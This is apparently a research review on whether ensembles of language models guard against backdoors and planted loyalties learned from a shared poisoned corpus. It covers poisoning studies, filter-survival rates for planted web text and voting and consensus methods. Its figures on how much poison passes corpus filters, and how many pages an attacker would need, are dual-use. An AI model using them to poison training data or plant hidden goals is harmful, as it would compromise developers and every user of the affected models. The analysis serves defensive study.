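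The second row of the table may be the most relevant to ensembles, because it involves no attacker. Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made this model choose misaligned actions more often, and other models trained on the same writing could share the tendency.

The evidence on seeds is better for a related effect, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models from four families to write insecure code, with two seeds each, and then had them complete sentences on unrelated subjects. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with only one seed, and the rest with neither.

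The seeds differ less than this count suggests. In all three mixed cases, the other seed moved the model in the same direction, but the shift was not statistically significant. Training on reckless medical advice instead of code made all 12 models misaligned. However, the test sentences also dealt with harm and safety, so that result partly reflects what the models learned directly.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. This sensitivity makes the effect less predictable for an attacker, but it wouldn't help an ensemble whose members all train on the same data, since they would share those properties.

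### Loyalty to one person

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The models learned to encourage users to take extreme actions that would help one politician, but only if the user already held certain extreme views.

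The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations at all three sizes, counting a conversation if any of the model's replies showed it. In conversations about a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100. The loyalty was much harder to plant than an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger and response, which reached nearly 100 percent in fewer than 1,000 examples under matched training conditions.

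Lamerton and Roger also trained three models with 7 billion parameters. Each saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times, mixed with a different amount of ordinary conversation. Poison made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the data, yet the loyalty appeared at similar rates, between 55.5 and 64.5 percent. By contrast, the preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted weakened as the share of poisoned data fell. A likely reason is that the loyalty, like a triggered backdoor, depends on a condition that ordinary conversations rarely meet.

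These results cover only one model family and only post-training. The behaviour is closer to a backdoor with a flexible trigger than to full loyalty, because the models learned to respond to a situation, not to look for ways to help the politician.

### Goals that a model pursues by planning

In the policy report *AI Integrity* (June 2026), Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for this but might soon acquire them.

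They say it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such a loyalty. Doing so may require precise changes to a model's behaviour, and web poisoning is imprecise because the attacker can't control whether the planted text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it influences the model as intended.

But Banerjee and Aarne give a reason to expect the problem to grow. They think a simple backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the same poisoning method could produce both. Data that give today's model a crude bias might give a more capable one a goal that it pursues on its own. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

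Some of the experiments above support this. Hu and colleagues planted their download command far more successfully in larger agents, and Draganov and colleagues succeeded in planting likings for more targets in larger Gemma models. But a command is a fixed action, and a liking involves no planning. Greater capability would help a model pursue a goal it already had, but vague or sparse poison might still not be enough to give it one.

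The closest test of a planted motive suggests that it would be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied midtraining, an extra stage in which a pretrained model is trained on more documents before post-training. They gave models from the Gemma and GLM families documents about AI dispatchers that assign ships to trade routes, either to maximise profit or to follow a charter of rules. The models then learned the task from examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

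When the motives later conflicted, the model usually acted on the planted one. After 190 million tokens of midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 percent of the time if its documents had favoured the charter, and chose profit 92 percent of the time if they had favoured profit. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the other motive cut these figures to 13 and 46 percent. The model trained on pro-charter documents still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

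The motive also generalised poorly. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent, but a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's only from 26 to 37 percent. In another Gemma model, the effect of midtraining was 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After that reinforcement learning, the model preferred profit despite its charter documents, even though both motives led to the same choice in the practice tasks.

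This fragility partly protects an ensemble. Members with different post-training could act on different motives even if they were all trained on the same planted documents, and their choices would then diverge. But the planted motive survived supervised fine-tuning on examples that favoured neither side. If every developer relied on such neutral examples, the motive could survive in all the models.

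### How far the evidence reaches

| What researchers planted | Stage of training | Model families | How consistent it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between companies or products | Pretraining | Two studies with five model sizes each | Present at every size, but often much weaker after fine-tuning |
| General liking for a person, place or religion | Fine-tuning, mostly on wholly poisoned data | Five: GPT, Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen | Present in nearly every model, at very different strengths |
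| General disposition towards misaligned choices | Pretraining | One, at one size | No repeated seeds, and a small effect in the harmful direction |
| Motive for choosing between actions | Midtraining | Two: Gemma and GLM | Strong in most models, but easily reversed |
| Loyalty to one politician | Fine-tuning | One: Qwen-2.5 | About 70% at three sizes |
| Goal pursued by planning | None | None | Not shown |

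The result that covers the most model families comes from fine-tuning, but an outsider would have to poison pretraining data to threaten a whole ensemble at once. To test whether the result carries over to pretraining, researchers would need to plant one preference in a shared pretraining corpus, train several families on it with several seeds each, and check whether the finished assistants all still favour the same thing.

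## How much training text do developers share, and has planted text reached it?

The largest open training corpora come almost entirely from a single web archive, Common Crawl, which OpenAI also uses. Developers filter the archive differently, so two corpora drawn from it can contain quite different documents. At least one page of deliberately generated junk has reached a released corpus, and accidental oddities have reached several companies' models. None of the cases below involved a backdoor.

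### Corpora made from Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that collects web pages and publishes them as an archive, usually with a new crawl every month or so. It lists many datasets that others have made from the archive, including C4, which Google made in 2019 to train its T5 models; CCNet from Meta; RefinedWeb, which a laboratory in Abu Dhabi made for its Falcon models; and FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024. Graf and colleagues report that the archive supplies 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3, the corpus for the open Olmo 3 models, and all of the documents in DCLM and FineWeb. If a developer trained one model on each of these three corpora, nearly all the text would still come from Common Crawl.

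*Paper Summary* (Bakshi, 2024) describes a review by Mozilla researchers, who found that 64 percent of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of the Common Crawl archive. Common Crawl made up 82 percent of the tokens in GPT-3's dataset, but only 60 percent of what the model saw in training.

The archive covers only part of the web. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) explains that the crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, that most of the text is in English, and that large sites such as Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Text planted on an obscure site might therefore never enter the archive.

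### What the largest companies disclose

The largest companies don't publish their training data, but a European Union law now requires them to summarise it, and enforcement began in August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. The other sources include pages from OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, conversations with users and text generated by earlier OpenAI models. The training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens.

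OpenAI doesn't give Common Crawl's share. But developers use the EU form to list "large" public datasets, meaning those with more than 3 percent of the public data of one type, such as text, according to the Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es (2025). Common Crawl presumably exceeds that figure for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps by a lot. Even naming Common Crawl is progress. When a Californian disclosure law took effect in January, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified any specific dataset, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin.

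Other large developers are vaguer. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes pages collected by its own crawler and datasets from third parties, some of them openly available. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, notes in *Gemma 4* that Google described sectors such as education and government where the form asks for named datasets. AIAL also assessed 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which version, and none named the websites it had crawled. AIAL's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries but none for 46 other models that the group thought needed one. It gave the highest grades to small open developers. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

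The missing crawl version matters because a page planted in 2026 can't be in a crawl from 2024. Two companies could both use Common Crawl, but the planted page could be in only one company's corpus. Their opt-out rules could also differ. OpenAI, for example, checks public datasets for sites that have opted out of its own crawler. Companies can also have text in common without using Common Crawl, because their own crawlers visit many of the same public pages. The overlap between the largest companies' corpora is therefore probably substantial, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

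### How much planted text would reach a corpus

Sharing an archive puts several models at risk only if planted text gets through the filters. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published an estimate for public comments on web pages. They worked with saved copies of pages and put nothing on real websites.

They first scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. In the saved copies, they replaced the existing comments with poison, a short question and answer of about 38 words. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's plain-text extractor and then its filters.

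| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Sampled page has comments | 3.4% |
| Inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together keep 5.5 percent of the pages that reach them, so the overall chance of inclusion is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

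or about 0.13 percent. The filters didn't single out the poison. They kept 7.2 percent of the same kind of page with its original comments, and the researchers found no significant difference.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. The comparison overstates the threat, because an attacker would have to reach every page with comments to get that much poison into the corpus. The number of pages an attacker would have to target for a given amount of poison is more informative, and the researchers estimate it at between 100,000 and 1 million for the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor.

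The estimate is probably too high because a page that shows comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate count in the same paper, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the chance of inclusion to about 0.03 percent. The researchers acknowledge that protections invisible in a saved page could lower it further. They also tested only one developer's filters, and a company with its own crawler might get a different result.

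Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages through advertisements, but that text did not reach the archive. The researchers examined more than 1 million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load.

### Rewriting removes some kinds of poison

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four kinds of poison from an earlier pretraining study. They inserted each kind into 257 to 310 documents that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

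| Planted text | What had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better | The claim | 65.3% |

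Paraphrasing keeps a passage's meaning but discards text that seems meaningless, including most triggers. If 250 documents contained the gibberish backdoor, only about three would still have it after rewriting, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant it in pretraining. Rewriting removes only about a third of planted claims. The strength of a preference seems to depend on its share of the text, and rewriting leaves the amount of clean text roughly the same, so an attack using planted claims would be weaker but could still work.

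So a developer who rewrites web text could avoid a backdoor that another developer's model learns from the same pages, though both models could still learn the same planted preference. Rewriting helps only if it replaces the original pages, because training on both versions leaves the trigger in the corpus.

### Deliberate junk in Common Crawl and FineWeb

People have already put misleading text online, hoping AI developers will collect it. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of several tools built by opponents of AI, in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors. Others, called crawler tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. These tools aren't designed to plant backdoors, but their output takes the same route into a training corpus as documents planted for that purpose would.

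The researchers looked for this material in Common Crawl by downloading archived pages and checking their contents. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Of these, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three addresses themselves, so the count is weak evidence of how widely other people use the tools.

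The researchers then checked whether any of the material had reached a released corpus. FineWeb covered crawls up to June 2025, by which time Common Crawl had archived 53 Nepenthes pages. They searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of the crawls, which could have included 36 of the 53 pages. They found one, a string of grammatical nonsense that FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5 percent confidence. Its timestamp matched that of the archived copy to the second.

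When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3 percent passed. At that rate, about one page in 36 should get through, which is consistent with the one page found. That page confirms, in a real corpus, that text written to trouble AI developers can get past their filters, though a single page of nonsense won't change a model's behaviour.

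The survival rates for larger samples show how differently three sets of filters treat the same text.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Pages from Iocaine, another tarpit | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
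| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The last row suggests that FineWeb and DCLM have far fewer documents in common than their shared source implies. Only 1.2 percent of a sample of 2,000 FineWeb documents passed the reconstructed DCLM filters. A backdoor could be just as unevenly distributed. If 1,000 poisoned documents survived at the same rates as Poison Fountain text, about 508 would pass the C4 filters, 130 the FineWeb filters and one the DCLM filters. If a model needs between 100 and 250 documents to learn the backdoor, the model trained on the C4-style corpus would learn it, the FineWeb model might, and the DCLM model wouldn't.

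DCLM's filters discard nearly everything, including 99.8 percent of the unfiltered pages, so the fact that they discard poisoned text does not show that they recognise it. Applied on its own, DCLM's quality classifier rated 42.6 percent of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 percent of real English web pages. The filters that removed this text did so because it looked like technical documentation, and they removed real documentation at an even higher rate.

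Code gets through even more easily. The filters for StarCoder2, a family of open coding models, kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found defects such as broken logic in 66.5 percent of the code documents and in 65.2 percent of those that the filters kept, so filtering barely improved the quality. The test assumes that someone has put the code in public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers collected theirs.

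The study also ran poisoned examples from three published attacks through the filters. The poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals. Filters like these can make two corpora differ by chance, but a developer can't count on them to remove poison from either.

### A nonsense phrase in two companies' models

Accidental errors offer some evidence of what happens once models have trained on such text. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". It seems to have begun when software digitised two papers from the 1950s and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the term turned up in Iranian papers, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

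To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error also appeared in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded from what is known about each model's training data that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

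That conclusion is plausible but not certain. GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so it may have been better at memorising rare text. The phrase could also have reached the later models by other routes, including scientific papers written with help from earlier models.

These results, published in April 2025, don't cover any model from 2026. A new test would be harder to interpret because the phrase is now well known as an error. A current model might complete the phrase, or avoid it, because it was trained on news articles about the mistake.

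### A string that developers were supposed to filter out

The other accident involves text that was meant to stay out of training. In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, included a unique "canary string" in its files so that developers could remove any document containing it and avoid training models on the answers. The string includes 32 hexadecimal digits, so the chance of guessing it is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. A model that reproduces it without searching the web has almost certainly seen it in training.

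Models from three companies have reproduced the canary string. In October 2024, *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason, 2024) passed on reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training, could reproduce it. GPT-4-base could also recite much of the code for several of the tests, so its training data evidently included some of the test files themselves. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an online post, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro outputs the string reliably. A follow-up, *Reasons to care about canary strings*, adds Claude Opus 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to the list.

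The newest of these models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from November 2025, so the posts don't show whether the models that have since replaced them have also memorized the string.

The companies may have kept the canary string for different reasons. According to the follow-up post, a Google employee confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings and looks for the text of test questions instead. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this method is stronger because it also catches copies that lack the string. Anthropic's case is more puzzling because the post's author understood the company's public statements to mean that it does filter on canaries. The string also appears in web pages that discuss BIG-bench, so a model can learn it without seeing any of the tests.

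For an ensemble, the string is a closer parallel to a trigger than the nonsense phrase is. It is an arbitrary sequence that can't be inferred from general knowledge, yet separately developed models learned it exactly, even though it was designed to be easy to remove. But nobody has reported how many copies each company's corpus contained, so the case can't be compared with the 250-document threshold. A model that has learned a string also doesn't necessarily have a backdoor.

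### The Pravda network

The best-known claim that propagandists have influenced several companies' models at once concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Many people took this as evidence that the network had poisoned the models' training data.

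A later study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in August 2025, found a much lower rate. They tested four chatbots, and about 5 percent of the answers repeated such claims. According to the researchers, most references to the network came from live web search, which tends to turn up its pages when reliable sites have written little on a subject. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference between the two results, since chatbots are more likely to repeat a false claim when few other sites cover the subject.

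A chatbot that searches the web adds the pages it finds to its prompt, so it can repeat a claim that isn't in its weights. Tests with search switched on therefore can't show whether the chatbot learned a claim in training. To find out, researchers would need to put the same questions to the same models without search, and use claims that the network published before the models' training data ended. The evidence from GPT-4-base and the canary string comes much closer to this standard, because that model had no search tool.

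The distinction also affects the remedy. If several chatbots repeated a false claim because they all retrieved the same page, blocking that page would correct them at once, but it wouldn't remove the claim from the weights of models that had learned it in training.

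## Why does comparing or combining the models fail to catch a shared backdoor?

Comparing models reveals a fault only if at least one of them lacks it. If they all learned the same backdoor, then averaging their outputs, taking a vote or checking for disagreement will make the planted answer look reliable. Software engineers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to protect critical systems by running several separately written programs at once.

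### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, N teams each write a program to the same specification. All N programs run on the same input, and the system takes the majority output. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

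The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the students made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and in the researchers' early analysis every shared fault affected programs from both universities.

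*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who disputed the experiment. The original conclusion was fairly modest. Knight and Leveson had tested one problem, and they said that N-version programming might still improve reliability, but by less than if the versions failed independently.

### The covariance term

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why joint failures should be more common than independence predicts. Imagine all the programs that a population of programmers might write, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would fail on input x. If two programs come at random from this population, the probability that both fail on a random input is

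E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be only the squared average, (E[θ])². The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely for any real task. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent expected under independence.

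Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a more general version for two systems that may have different weaknesses. If a(x) and b(x) are their chances of failing on input x, then

P(both fail) = E[a(X)] × E[b(X)] + Cov(a(X), b(X)).

The covariance is positive when both systems tend to fail on the same inputs. It can also be negative, in which case they fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Ghanem lists overlapping training data as one source of positive covariance and notes that models from different vendors typically share some training data, which exposes them to the same poisoned data.

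A shared backdoor is an extreme case of this covariance. On almost every input, both models have a low chance of failing, but on the few inputs with the trigger, both will almost certainly fail.

### Ordinary errors in language models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether programs written by AI fail independently. In one, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the trial cases. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. In the most common mistake, many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains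 them.

Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and a vote easily corrects a lone bad program. Voting did not correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems in all. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. Mixing models therefore helped somewhat, but the failures were still far from independent.

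Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so it may be harder to build a diverse ensemble from better models.

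Newer studies also found that models tend to make errors together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

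These are all ordinary errors, and shared training text is only one possible cause. A question with a plausible wrong answer could mislead models trained on quite different text. The results show that models from different companies, with different designs, don't necessarily fail independently, but they don't measure how often models share a backdoor.

A low correlation between the models' errors on ordinary questions wouldn't rule out a shared backdoor either. Suppose two models each get 5 percent of ordinary questions wrong, independently, but both always fail on a trigger that appears in one request in a million. The overall correlation between their failures is about 0.00002, which no benchmark would distinguish from zero, yet the pair offers no protection on triggered requests.

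### Five models trained on one poisoned corpus

To see how much a shared corpus can matter, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it contains enough poison to plant a backdoor. If it does, each of five models picks up the backdoor with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and a model with the backdoor always gives the planted answer after the trigger. The 0.95 is assumed, but it is cautious given that the backdoor took hold in all 24 of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents.

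On a triggered input, one model fails with probability 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. A majority of the five fails with probability

0.01 × P(at least 3 of 5 have the backdoor) ≈ 0.01 × 0.9988 ≈ 0.00999.

If the models failed independently at the same individual rate of 0.0095, the probability of a majority failing would be about 0.0000085, roughly 1,200 times less.

| Number of models | Majority fails, shared corpus | Majority fails, independent failures |
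|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950% | 0.950% |
| 3 | 0.993% | 0.027% |
| 5 | 0.999% | 0.00085% |
| Very many | 1.000% | Close to zero |

With a shared corpus, adding models makes the result slightly worse. Eckhardt and Lee found the general rule that when more than half of the possible versions fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to contain a failing majority. If the models had picked up the backdoor only 30 percent of the time, a vote among five models would have lowered the failure rate from 0.30 to 0.16 percent.

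The covariance formula leads to the same conclusion for any two of the models. Both fail on a triggered input with probability 0.01 × 0.95² = 0.009025. Independence predicts 0.0095² ≈ 0.00009, so the covariance is about 0.0089 and accounts for 99 percent of the joint failure probability. The two models fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, and this ratio is one divided by the chance of a poisoned corpus. If that chance were one in 10,000, the absolute risk would be lower, but assuming independence would underestimate it by a factor of 10,000.

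To find where the covariance comes from, let Z be 1 if the corpus is poisoned and 0 if it isn't, and let F₁ and F₂ record whether each model fails. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, use a standard identity for groups of AI agents that rely on shared evidence:

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z]).

In the five-model example, once Z is known, knowing whether one model has the backdoor doesn't help predict whether another does. The expected conditional covariance is therefore zero, and all of the covariance comes from the shared corpus. He and Yu also prove that a group of any size can depend on a single fault. Their paper is about agents that read the same faulty document or data feed, but the argument also applies to a shared training corpus.

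Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters the ensemble is worth. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for N voters with average correlation ρ:

effective number of voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The correlation between failures in the example is about 0.95, so the five models are worth about 1.04 independent ones.

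### Averaging reduces variance but leaves bias

Averaging works by cancelling differences between models. Suppose M models each estimate a number, with the same bias and variance and the same covariance between each pair. The expected squared error of their average is

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance.

Bias is the gap between the right answer and the average answer over many training runs. Variance measures how much the answers from individual runs differ from that average.

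For the backdoor, the poisoned corpus and the triggered input are fixed, and each model's output is the probability it gives to the planted answer, which should be 0. A model with the backdoor gives 1 and a model without it gives 0. Since 95% of runs produce a model with the backdoor, the average output is 0.95, the squared bias is 0.9025, and the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Runs with different seeds are independent once the corpus is fixed, so their covariance is zero.

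One model therefore has an expected squared error of 0.950, and the average of five has 0.912. Even an infinite ensemble would have an error of 0.9025, so averaging can remove at most 5 percent of the error. Averaging would help far more if the models' outputs differed mainly by chance, because variance would then make up most of the error.

If the calculation covers every corpus that might have been collected, rather than one poisoned corpus, the shared poison shows up as covariance instead of bias. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the variance of an average of N votes, each correct with probability p and with pairwise correlation ρ, approaches p(1 − p)ρ as N grows. In the five-model example, adding models cannot reduce the variance below about 0.0089, which is the covariance calculated earlier.

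### Disagreement measures differences between runs

Deep ensembles use disagreement between models as a sign that a prediction is uncertain. Disagreement measures only variance, so it doesn't detect an error that every model makes. If all five models in an ensemble have the backdoor, their outputs on a triggered input are identical and the measured uncertainty is zero, so the system reports high confidence in the planted answer.

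A monitor that sends the most disputed answers to a person could overlook the triggered ones, because answers to a triggered input usually vary less than answers to a difficult question. When five models without the backdoor split three to two on a yes-or-no question, their answers have a variance of 0.24. On a triggered input, the average variance between runs is only 0.0475.

Correlated errors make disagreement among models a weaker warning sign even without an attack. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine language models that judged examples on which human annotators sometimes disagreed. The panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges, and disagreement among the models did not reliably predict disagreement among people.

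### Voting adds false assurance

A vote among the five models gives the planted answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where the corpus is poisoned. The vote can also make people trust that answer more, because someone who assumes that each model errs independently on one question in ten would put the chance of all five being wrong at one in 100,000. On a triggered input, all five may give the same answer because of the same poisoned data, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

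*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found this problem in panels of language models used as judges. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and shared errors made their consensus look stronger than it was. The paper proposes a filter that gives less weight to agreement between judges known to make the same errors. That could help with ordinary mistakes, but to learn that the models fail together on a backdoor, the filter would need examples containing the trigger. A defender with those examples would already have found the backdoor.

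More elaborate voting rules face the same limit. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose borrowing protocols that let a computer network work correctly even when some machines behave maliciously. Tolerating f faulty models takes at least 3f + 1 models, so a group of four can tolerate one. If poison in a shared corpus corrupts more than one of the four, the protocol's guarantee no longer applies. deVadoss and Artzt recognise the danger of common-mode failures and recommend using different training data as well as different designs.

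### Consensus sampling

Voting works best when answers are short enough to match exactly, because two language models rarely write the same long text. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) introduces a method that instead compares the probabilities the models give to a text and can decline to answer.

The method takes k models and two settings. The number s says how many of the models the guarantee relies on being safe, and R is the maximum number of rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and has it produce an answer y. It then calculates the probability that every model gives to y and accepts the answer with probability

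(mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities).

If only a few models find y likely, the numerator is small and the algorithm will probably reject it. After R rejections it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any prompt and any set of unsafe answers,

P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (mean risk of the safest s models),

where a model's risk is its own probability of giving an unsafe answer. The algorithm doesn't need to know which models are safe or what counts as unsafe.

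Suppose there are five models, with s = 3 and R = 4, and a triggered prompt has only two possible answers, one harmful and one normal. A clean model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.001, and a poisoned one with probability 0.99. The paper's formula for the algorithm's output gives the exact results.

| Poisoned models | Harmful answer | Normal answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
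| 2 of 5 | 0.24% | 80.9% | 18.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 78.7% | 2.4% | 18.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

With two of the five models poisoned, the three safest have a mean risk of 0.001, so the theorem limits the chance of the harmful answer to 0.4 percent. The actual chance with consensus sampling is 0.24 percent, while picking one model at random would give the harmful answer about 40 percent of the time. An ordinary majority vote would do nearly as well here, at about 0.3 percent, because the answers are short. Unlike a majority vote, consensus sampling could offer similar protection for long answers.

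When all five models are poisoned, the mean risk of the safest three is 0.99 and the bound is 3.96, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The models agree completely, so the algorithm accepts the first answer it draws and never abstains. From outside, this looks the same as an ensemble with no poisoned models.

Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, which in this example means at least three. Breaking into three separate development projects would be hard, but poisoning one corpus that all five models use could be enough.

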